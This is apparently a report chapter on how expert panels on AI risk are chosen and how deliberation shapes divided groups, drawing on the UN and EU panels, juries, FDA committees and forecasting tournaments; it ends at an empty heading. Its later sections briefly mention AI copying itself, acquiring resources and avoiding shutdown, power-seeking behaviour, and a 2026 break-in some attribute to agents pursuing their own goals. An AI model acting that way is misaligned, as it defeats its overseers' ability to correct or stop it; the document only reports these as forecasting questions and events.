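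A government that wants more influence can try to change who selects the members. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House whether the United States could get the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson replaced as chair of the IPCC. The next year the US government backed Rajendra Pachauri, who defeated Watson in a vote of member governments. If the aim was a milder assessment, it failed, because the IPCC's next report, in 2007, called the warming of the climate "unequivocal". IPCC reports have hundreds of authors and go through two rounds of review, so replacing the chair may not change them much.

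Defenders of government involvement argue that governments are more likely to accept a report if they helped choose its authors. One IPCC contributor told researchers that "half a dozen white European men" could write a good climate report, but that it would have a fraction of the impact. Greater impact doesn't show that a more representative team gets the science right more often. Standring argues separately that it does, because people with different experience ask different questions.

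### An executive proposes and states appoint: the UN panel

The UN's secretary-general drew up the list of members for its AI panel, and the General Assembly appointed them. Anyone could apply online between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* listed the selection criteria as expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes, with "due consideration" for government nominees. The job is unpaid, which favours people whose employers will give them the time.

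António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office) had independently reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates. He then recommended 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two people of any nationality.

The General Assembly approved the list of 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and 2 abstentions. According to the UN's record, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". This was an objection to having the panel at all, not to the choice of members.

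Ukraine abstained and objected to Russia's nominee, partly because of his job helping to manage a leading state-owned bank. The UN's *Panel Members* lists the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't reject him without withholding its support from the other 39 people on it. Any executive who presents a complete list has this advantage, since states will usually accept a few members they dislike to avoid losing the rest.

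Voting on each name could have been worse. Russia's supporters might have traded votes with supporters of another doubtful candidate, and scientists from unpopular countries would have struggled to get elected whatever their merits. A better remedy would have been to publish a provisional list and the candidates' declarations of interests a month before the vote, and to answer objections in writing. States could then have challenged one person without risking the rejection of the whole list.

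Governments had disagreed about their own role from the start. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel, and more say over nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Few developing countries have large AI companies or research laboratories, so a panel chosen on scientific reputation alone might have few members who knew their problems. The compromise gave governments the right to nominate candidates and a single vote on the list.

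There was much wider agreement on protecting the panel from large technology companies. Yet the limit of two members per nationality did not restrict the number from American companies. The four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and the UN lists them under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. The limit of two members per affiliation applies to each company, not to the industry as a whole. At least eight members also hold posts at American universities, though only two are listed as American.

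An Oxford proposal would have given states more power over appointments and companies less. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that the General Assembly elect a council of 40 states, including the leading AI countries. The secretary-general would propose 15 to 20 experts and the council would approve them. These experts could not currently work for a company or a government, or earn significant consulting income from either. Separate working groups of 15 to 20 members could each include up to three people with industry ties.

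The proposal restricts who can serve on the panel to make it scientifically rigorous, and lets states approve the choice to make it politically legitimate. Morse and colleagues argue that states will take more notice of a report they have had some influence over. They would even have let the council change the report's wording by a two-thirds majority (27 of 40 states).

A council that can reject experts may reject those whose findings it expects to dislike. The ban on government ties wouldn't prevent this, because scientists can share a government's views without working for it. The ban would also exclude researchers at public laboratories, some of whom test advanced models without a company's permission. The UN's method gives states less influence and allows more industry ties. It isn't clear that a council would have won over the United States, which objected to the UN doing this work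 at all.

### A regulator selects from an open call: the EU panel

The European Commission chooses the members of the EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the Commission's own AI Office. It selects them from people who answer a public call. If two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one whose sex has fewer members on the panel. Suitable candidates who are not selected go on a reserve list. The members recommend a chair and vice-chair from among themselves, and the Commission makes the appointments.

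National quotas take up much of the panel. Under the European Commission's regulation, each EU member state should have between one and three members, as should Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the wider European Economic Area (EEA). People from these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of the 60. Giving each country one seat fills half the panel. If the Commission also fills all 12 seats open to other nationalities, 18 are left for the strongest remaining candidates from the 30 countries.

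Zenner explains that member states got the quotas because the Commission needed their approval for the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would have an expert ready to advise on the most advanced AI. The regulation lets the Commission leave a country out if none of its applicants meet the criteria, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Zenner wanted the Commission to use this exception.

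The European Commission seems to have made little use of it. Its published list includes people from all 27 member states, Iceland and Norway, but nobody from Liechtenstein. Seven countries, including Germany and Sweden, have the maximum of three members, so the Commission could not have added another person from any of them, however good the candidate. Forty-nine members come from the EU and its EEA partners, one more than the minimum, and 11 come from elsewhere.

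Some of those 11 seats went to the kind of people Zenner had in mind, including Bengio, Adam Gleave, who co-founded the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. One of the European seats went to Marius Hobbhahn, a German who co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. So the national quotas did not keep specialists in advanced AI off the panel, though they may have reduced their number. The quotas also have a practical use, because national authorities can ask the panel for help, and a member who knows the country's language and institutions may be better placed to give it.

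According to the Commission, most members work in academia, and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Its summary of their expertise lists subjects such as model evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. Fundamental rights aren't in the summary, although the regulation mentions them and some members are lawyers or ethicists. A regulator tends to recruit for the work it already plans to do, which makes it less likely to find people who think it has chosen the wrong tasks.

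The Commission also decides whether to renew members after two years, so a member who embarrasses the AI Office with a warning it would rather not act on may worry about reappointment. The argument for leaving appointments to the Commission is that a regulator has to answer for its decisions and needs advice it can use, while an outside body might appoint brilliant people who couldn't help with enforcement. The Commission could keep most of the benefit of choosing members itself and reduce the pressure on them by appointing them for a single, longer term.

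### A chair selects: the International AI Safety Report

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, chooses its writers and has final responsibility for the text. Governments and international bodies nominate the members of its advisory panel, which comments on the drafts but can't overrule him.

Letting one person choose the members is fast. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit. The IPCC took five months just to choose authors for its seventh assessment, and their first main report is due in 2028. One person can also build a team whose skills fit together, and readers know whom to hold responsible if the team is unbalanced.

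A chair may pick people they already know and trust, who will often share the chair's assumptions. Bengio has repeatedly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a team of his close colleagues would have been predictable. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has a broader author list. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of his fears, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" and doubt many predictions of catastrophe. This breadth depended on Bengio's willingness to invite critics, and a different chair could have left them out without breaking any rule about the balance of views.

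A chair's choices can also affect who sits on other panels. Three of the report's contributors besides Bengio (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) now sit on the UN panel. They are prominent scientists who might have been appointed anyway. But serving on one international panel makes a person easier to find for the next, so an early chair may influence later appointments without having a formal role in them.

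If the chair picks much of the team, the government has to choose the chair carefully. It could appoint two co-chairs who publicly disagree about the risk and let each pick half of the writers. This would probably be slower, and the co-chairs might pick the most combative people they knew. A milder option would be to appoint one chair and let a deputy from the other camp pick a quarter of the writers.

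### The contending parties strike names: the 1964 smoking committee

In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, needed a committee to judge whether smoking was harmful. He could expect the tobacco industry to attack any finding against it. In July he met representatives of medical charities, government agencies, the American Medical Association and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group. Together they compiled a list of more than 150 scientists and doctors.

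The committee's report, *Smoking and Health* (1964), describes how each organisation could veto any name on the list over the following month without giving a reason. The organisers also took particular care to remove anyone who had taken a public position on smoking and health. Terry then chose ten people from the remaining names. The tobacco industry and the American Cancer Society could therefore each block any candidate, and neither could put its own candidate on the committee against the other's wishes.

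The rule about public positions also applied to staff. The committee's first executive director lost the job after telling a newspaper that the evidence suggested tobacco was a health hazard. About half of the committee's ten members smoked.

In January 1964 the committee reported that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men. The industry could dispute the science, but the method's main strength was that the industry could hardly complain about the members, because it had had the chance to reject any of them. The committee still got some things wrong, such as classing smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, a judgement the Surgeon General reversed in 1988.

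The committee lost little by leaving out people with public positions, because the researchers who had linked smoking to cancer had already published their data. A statistician who had never commented publicly on tobacco could read those studies and check them. Careful outsiders could also agree on an answer once they had read the evidence.

This method is less suited to AI. Many of the people who know most about how AI might escape human control have signed open letters, given interviews or written articles about it, so a rule against public positions would exclude them. And when the disagreement is deep, reading the same papers may not lead newcomers to agree the way it did in 1964.

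Unlimited vetoes also work badly in a divided field. If nine organisations screen a list of 150 people and each independently vetoes 10% of them, about 58 people remain. If each vetoes 30%, only about six remain, which is too few for a committee of ten. In practice, allies would veto many of the same people, so more would remain, but the organisers might still run out of candidates.

American courts limit how many potential jurors each side can veto. In most federal trials for serious crimes, the prosecution can remove six without giving a reason, and the defence can remove ten. These peremptory strikes let each side remove the people it fears most, so the final jury should have fewer extreme members. Judges can also dismiss jurors who are plainly biased.

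Lawyers have often used peremptory strikes to remove potential jurors because of their race. The US Supreme Court banned this in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), but a lawyer can usually offer some other reason, such as a juror's manner or job. Curtis Flowers, a Black man from Mississippi, stood trial six times for the same murders. Across those trials, the prosecutor struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors he could have removed. The Supreme Court overturned Flowers's conviction in 2019. Arizona abolished peremptory strikes in 2022.

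Letting each side strike candidates could remove a minority view from an expert panel, even if both sides get the same number of strikes. Suppose 18 of 24 candidates think a risk is small and six think it is large. If each side strikes six of the other's candidates, the 12 who are left all think the risk is small. An appointing body that uses strikes should therefore first guarantee each main position some seats, and let opponents choose only which of that position's candidates fill them. It should also require written reasons for each strike, so that it can notice if a company always strikes the people who have tested its models.

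### Selection by lot from a qualified pool

If panel members are chosen by lottery, nobody makes the final choice. The political theorist Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that lotteries are useful because they keep bad reasons out of a decision. They also keep out good reasons, so a lottery makes most sense when officials have already used those to decide who is qualified, and only favouritism or guesswork would separate the remaining candidates.

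The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has drawn lots for decades to choose the committee that selects its leaders. Volunteers must have taken part in its recent work. The organisers publish the list of volunteers and announce in advance which public numbers, such as the results of a future state lottery, they will feed into a published formula. The formula picks ten voting members, no more than two from the same employer. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody rigged the draw. Many of the volunteers work for large technology companies, so corporate influence is a concern, as it is for an AI panel.

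For a panel on AI risk, the appointing body would publish its entry requirements, screen applicants for conflicts of interest and confirm that they were willing to serve. It would then group the remaining applicants by discipline, and perhaps by view, and draw names in public. If officials draw names before asking people whether they will serve, those most concerned about the risk may be the most likely to accept, and the panel will no longer be a random sample.

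A lottery leaves power with whoever writes the entry requirements. If the UN had drawn 40 names from the qualified applicants in its pool, Guterres could not have favoured anyone in the final choice, but his staff would still have decided who was qualified. Ukraine would also have had the same complaint unless the screening had removed the Russian candidate. Drawing separately from each discipline and camp prevents the worst imbalances, but it can't ensure that the members have complementary skills. For example, three computer-security experts might all specialise in the same kind of attack.

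Drawing panel members by lot can leave out the most eminent person in a field, and it is hard to persuade a government to accept that. One answer is to appoint a few indispensable specialists directly and draw the rest. The appointing body should decide how many to appoint directly before it sees the results of the draw, or it will be tempted to add a favourite who missed out.

### The assessed party picks its own assessor

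All of these methods keep the final choice away from the companies whose products the panel will assess. But six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are about to choose their own auditors. They have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know all the standards.

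Governments and the public may rely on an auditor's findings much as they rely on an assessment panel's. A company can hire the auditor it expects to be most lenient and replace one that proves too strict. Auditors know this, and even an honest firm may give a good client the benefit of the doubt because each doubtful point seems minor compared with the next contract. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress required listed companies to have independent directors hire the auditor, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client.

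An experiment in India tested what happens when the assessed party no longer chooses its assessor. Industrial plants in Gujarat normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other staff to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

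Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, even when the true level was well above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants also cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. But it shows that the same profession, and often the same firms, reported much more honestly under different rules.

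Companies have a reasonable argument for choosing their own AI auditors. An auditor may see unreleased models and security weaknesses, and a company should be able to refuse one that it doesn't trust to keep them secret. Auditors chosen this way can still be critical, as METR was of Anthropic's February risk report after Anthropic gave it access to confidential evidence. But this example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the public can't see which evaluators a company decided not to invite.

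The US government could deal with the concern about secrecy by approving a list of auditors for security and competence and letting each company strike one or two. It could then assign the rest by lot and pay them from a fund that all six companies contributed to. Repeating some of the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second person could measure the smoke from the same chimney. For AI, the second auditor would need the same access to the company's models and records, and the two might disagree about what they found.

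## What deliberation does to a divided group

Panel members who disagree have to talk to each other, so a body that appoints them partly for their opinions needs to know how discussion affects those opinions. Discussion might bring two camps together by giving each the other's evidence, pull everyone towards the camp with more seats, or leave opinions unchanged. Researchers have seen all three results, and who is in the group and how it votes help explain which one occurs.

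### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussion. If twelve people who are somewhat worried about a risk discuss it for a day, they will probably leave more worried, and a group that starts out somewhat relaxed will probably leave more relaxed.

One explanation is that members of a like-minded group mostly know arguments for one side. Each worried member knows several reasons to worry, including some that are new to the others, and few reasons to be calm. If five members start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds, each moves to 67%. Sharing the evidence then takes them all to 97%, and they are right to become more extreme. But if all five read the same paper, they should stay at 67%, though hearing it from four colleagues may still feel like confirmation.

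The other explanation is that members compare themselves with one another. Someone who likes to think of herself as more cautious than most people finds that everyone in the room is cautious, and becomes more cautious to stay ahead of them. Learning what the others think is enough to cause this, even if she hears no new argument. The two explanations call for different remedies. An appointing body can widen the pool of arguments by choosing different people, and a chair can limit comparison by keeping members' opinions private for a time.

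*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The researchers screened them to make each group like-minded, and sent home Boulder residents who liked the Republican vice-president, Dick Cheney. Ten groups, mostly of six people, discussed whether states should allow same-sex civil unions, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

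The liberals became more liberal on all three questions and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Opinions within each group also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, points out that this happened even in anonymous statements, so people were not just going along with the group in public.

The experiment had only ten groups, and none mixed people from the two cities, so it can't show that mixing would have prevented the shift. The questions were also largely about values, so there was no correct answer for the groups to find. For an expert panel, the loss of variety may matter more than the shift itself. If three of the twelve members doubt the main conclusion at first but no longer do by the end of the week, readers will see a unanimous panel and may mistake it for twelve separate confirmations.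 Sunstein (2009) adds that members of an isolated group can learn to dismiss what outsiders know, which leaves nothing to interrupt the process.

Deliberation can shift a group's judgment even when its members disagree. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries' punitive awards against companies were systematically higher than the median award their members had privately favoured beforehand. They attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry": people who wanted a higher award had more persuasive arguments. A panel estimating a risk could be skewed in either direction, because "we can't rule it out" is an easy argument for a higher number and "nobody has ever seen it happen" is an easy argument for a lower one.

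### What happens to a minority on a jury

Researchers have studied juries more than any other deliberating group. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries in Chicago and Brooklyn and compared them with the verdicts.

| Guilty votes on first ballot | Number of juries | Acquitted | No verdict | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
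| 0 | 26 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 5 | 41 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 to 11 | 105 | 5% | 9% | 86% |
| 12 | 43 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Of the 146 juries that began with a majority and a minority, about 87% reached the majority's verdict, about 4% reached the minority's, and the rest failed to agree. If panels work this way, an appointing body that gives one camp eight of the twelve seats has nearly settled the answer.

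That conclusion would be too strong, because a majority may prevail by being right. The evidence that persuaded eight jurors at the start may persuade the other four after a closer look. Interviews with former jurors by Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay (1995) also suggest that juries often talk for some time before the first ballot, so some persuasion may have happened by then.

Dennis Devine and colleagues reviewed 45 years of research in *Jury Decision Making* (2001) and confirmed that the first majority usually wins, but found that the defence has an advantage. A jury of twelve that starts with seven or fewer votes for conviction will probably acquit. It takes ten or more to make conviction probable, and eight or nine could go either way. This is probably because jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so those who favour acquittal have an easier case to make. The wording of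 a panel's mandate could have a similar effect. For example, asking whether anyone has shown that a system is safe, rather than whether anyone has shown that it is dangerous, could make a worried minority's case easier and a relaxed minority's harder.

Michael Saks and Mollie Marti (1997) combined 17 studies, covering some 2,000 juries, that compared juries of six with juries of twelve. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer, and failed to reach a verdict more often. They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately.

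Probability explains part of this. If 10% of the population holds some view, a random jury of twelve has a 72% chance of including at least one person who holds it, and a jury of six has a 47% chance. The chance of including at least two is 34% for twelve and only 11% for six. The second person matters a great deal. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. A single ally who gave the right answer cut these errors by about three-quarters.

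A majority doesn't have to listen to dissenters if the voting rule lets it decide without them. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, in *Inside the Jury* (1983), had 69 mock juries consider the same murder case under different rules. Juries that needed only eight or ten of twelve votes finished sooner than those that needed all twelve, and members of small factions took less part in the discussion. Shari Diamond, Mary Rose and Beth Murphy (2006) studied recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors can return a verdict. The jurors knew the rule, and some majorities stopped answering the holdouts once they had six votes.

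On the EU's Scientific Panel, 31 of the 60 members can send the AI Office a formal warning without persuading the other 29. Requiring unanimity would be worse, because one member could block every warning. The panel could instead require the 31 to answer the others' objections in writing before the vote.

### How mixed membership changes the discussion

Samuel Sommers (2006) tested whether a jury's racial make-up changes what its members discuss. He assigned people from a Michigan jury pool to about 30 six-person mock juries, either all White or with four White and two Black members. Each jury watched a summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. The mixed juries talked for about 51 minutes on average and the all-White juries for about 38. The mixed juries also mentioned more case facts (about 30 versus 26) and made fewer factual errors (about four versus seven).

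White jurors accounted for part of the difference between the mixed and all-White juries. Those on mixed juries raised more facts and made fewer mistakes than those on all-White juries, and they were less inclined to convict even before the discussion began. Sommers's result suggests that people prepare more carefully when they expect to face someone who may see things differently. For example, an engineer at an AI company might double-check a claim about a safeguard if a critic of the company were going to hear it.

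Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson (2012) found that the racial makeup of the jury pool affected verdicts in real trials in two Florida counties. The pool on a given day sometimes included Black citizens and sometimes, by chance, did not. When the pool was all White, juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of White ones. When it had at least one Black member, they convicted 71% of Black defendants and 73% of White ones, so Black defendants were no longer convicted more often.

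Chance decided the make-up of the jury pools, so this is unusually good evidence that membership changes results. But it doesn't show that discussion was the reason. A Black person in the pool often didn't end up on the jury, but could still affect who did, because lawyers who used a strike on that person had one fewer to use on others. A list of candidates for an expert panel can work in the same way. Adding one credible sceptic may change which other candidates look moderate, even if the sceptic never serves.

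### How FDA committees changed the way they vote

Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, each giving their reasons. In 1999 the chair of the committee reviewing Vioxx called first on a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one". In August 2007 the agency told its committees to vote simultaneously. Members now press a button and wait until after the count to say how they voted and why.

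The FDA was worried that members would copy each other, which economists call herding. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of judging a drug correctly, and that before the meeting a good drug and a bad one are equally likely. The first two members vote yes. If the third knows that both voted honestly, the odds that the drug is good are 16 to 1. Even if the third privately thinks it is bad, the odds only fall to 4 to 1, so the sensible vote is still yes. Every later member is in the same position. An 11 to 0 vote may then reflect only the first two members' opinions, and there is about a 6% chance that both were wrong.

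Real members also discuss the drug before they vote, so the effect should be weaker. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, measured the effect using 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. Using a statistical model of the votes, they estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of the votes cast in turn would otherwise have gone the other way.

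A committee can look much more united than it is even if only 9% of its members copy earlier votes. When Newham and Midjord simulated a question on which yes and no were equally likely to be right, copying raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%. Temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for a particular meeting, were more likely than regular members to be influenced by earlier votes (55% versus 38%). Patient representatives were the least likely, at 32%.

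Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, give a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. They argue that people who expect to hear others' votes and reasons before voting have less need to speak during the discussion. Under simultaneous voting, the discussion is their only chance to find out what colleagues know. Chan and Markou analysed transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, measuring the breadth of each discussion by how far apart its words were in meaning. After the switch to simultaneous voting, discussions were broader and members spoke for more equal lengths of time. The share of questions that members addressed to each other rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The broader discussion statistically accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous votes.

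The committees' recommendations may have improved too. Of the new drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 under the old system and 5 of 145 under the new one later left the market over safety or effectiveness. Of the drugs approved without the FDA's most serious warning, 14 of 43 under the old system and 6 of 68 under the new one later received it. Problems have had more time to appear in the older drugs. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the fall in new warnings remained clear, but there were too few withdrawals to tell whether those had fallen too.

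The main weakness of both studies is that every committee switched at the same time, so none kept the old system for comparison. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years. Chan and Markou got similar results when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change and when they compared meetings with the same chair, which makes other causes less likely. But their measure of a discussion's range would also rise if members wandered off the subject. Still, simultaneous voting takes almost no extra effort, so a panel doesn't need to be certain why it works before adopting it.

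Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of speaking order. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, studied divided votes on a heart device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members seated where they would speak later were more likely to be in the minority, whether voting was simultaneous or sequential. If late speakers mostly copied earlier ones, one would expect them to be in the minority less often. Perhaps the early speakers set the subject, and people with other concerns spoke too late to win support for them. A chair can vary who speaks first, or ask someone with an unusual concern to begin.

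Panel members who disagree with the majority also tend to talk more. In *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022) counted the words that voting members spoke at 49 meetings from 2011 to 2016. Members spoke about 1,250 words each on average, and women spoke less than men. Each additional 100 words was associated with about 4% higher odds of abstaining or voting against the majority. Members who had attended more meetings were more likely to vote against approval, as were members who were neither doctors nor biostatisticians.

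Biostatisticians spoke the most, partly because colleagues asked them to explain the trial results. They also made up a larger share of unanimous panels (16%) than of divided ones (11%). Maisel-Campbell and colleagues think biostatisticians help a panel agree by settling doubts about the data. But the FDA may also assign more of them to panels on certain kinds of device, and those panels would have agreed anyway. If biostatisticians do settle such doubts, a panel on AI risk might get the same help from someone who designs model tests but has no public position on the danger.

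Some reformers would prefer FDA committees to discuss a product without voting on it. *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a survey of more than 400 current and former members in which 95% wanted to keep votes on benefits and risks. The word counts are a reason to keep voting, because if dissenters talk more than their colleagues, an official who judged a committee's opinion from the discussion alone could easily think it more divided than it was.

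### When AI sceptics and worried experts talked for eight weeks

FDA committees usually meet for a day, and few of their members have spent years arguing in public about the drug. Two Forecasting Research Institute projects more closely resemble a panel on AI catastrophe.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months estimating the chances of various disasters. They forecast alone at first and then in teams, and the organizers rewarded them for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Critics said that many participants had stopped engaging with their teams and that few of the experts knew the case for AI risk well.

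The institute designed its next project, which ran in April and May 2023, to meet those criticisms. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical about AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls with someone from the other side every two weeks. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31.

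At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they were encouraged by how seriously governments and the public were taking the risk after GPT-4 came out, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

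Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to list the best arguments on each side, the two groups' lists largely matched. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The two groups were also much closer on some questions than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while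 the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best 33. The table shows how the median member of each group would respond to five of them.

| If this happened by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25% | 0.1% |
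| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 25% | 1% |

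Each group would have changed its views most in response to people like its own members. The concerned group trusted safety researchers, whose opinions made no difference to the sceptics. Several often-debated events, such as faster economic growth or a law requiring tests of AI systems, would not have changed the view of either group's median member. The last event in the table was among the best at bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether it happens would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

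Part of the reason is that people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimates on average, because if they did, they should change them already. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A sceptic this confident will seem immovable in advance, even if a surprising event would change their mind.

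The project had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so its results can't show how divided the profession is. It also tested whether people would change their minds when nobody required them to agree. If the participants had needed to write a joint report with a single number, they might have bargained their way to 5% without anyone changing their beliefs. For comparison, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scientists who had taken part in such projects on other subjects. About 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

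### What has happened since

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters' median date for AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that year that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all the questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who saw more long-term danger were neither better nor worse forecasters. An appointing body therefore can't use these results to decide which group to seat.

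Most of the questions from 2023 stay open until 2030. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 is the kind of real event sceptics had asked for, but it doesn't by itself answer the question about evaluators, which requires evaluators to conclude that AI can do three separate things. The sceptics would also have changed their views slightly if the United States and China had joined an international organisation that promotes AI safety standards. The UN panel is not such an organisation, because it assesses evidence and leaves standards to others.

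Another question was whether developers would disable an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behavior". People who blamed the break-in on poor cybersecurity and people who saw it as agents pursuing their own goals could disagree about whether any shutdown that followed should count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open the larger question of how far to trust one side's estimate for 2100 if that side proves mostly right about AI in 2030.

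### How far expert panels resemble juries

The initial majority probably wins over fewer opponents on an expert panel than on a jury. Jurors are strangers who will never meet again, have no published opinions to defend and have to reach a verdict, so a juror in a minority of two has little to lose by giving in. Experts often know each other and can usually finish without agreeing. They also have careers and reputations to protect, so a scientist who has written a book on the subject has a lot to lose by giving in.

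Reputation can't be the whole explanation for stubbornness, though. Rosenberg and colleagues concealed the participants' names in their report, and the participants still hardly changed their views. Temporary FDA members, who are most like jurors, paid more attention to earlier votes than regular members did, which suggests that experience matters too. An appointing body that fills a panel with newcomers for a single meeting may therefore see more of the conformity found in juries.

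Chan and Markou found that committees whose members had served together more often had wider discussions, perhaps because people are less afraid of looking foolish in front of colleagues they know. But members of a small research field may have to review each other's papers and grant applications for decades, and some will keep an objection to themselves to preserve a friendship.

The pressure on a panel to reach a verdict depends on its rules. A chair who insists on a single agreed text recreates some of the conditions of a jury, and the minority has to choose between giving in and delaying everyone. The jury findings about who raises which facts probably apply to expert panels better than the findings about which side prevails, because experts and jurors both have limited time and both prepare differently for an audience that may disagree. Experts also bring their own knowledge, while all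 jurors hear the same trial, so a panel loses more information than a jury does when someone is left out.

### What this means for choosing members

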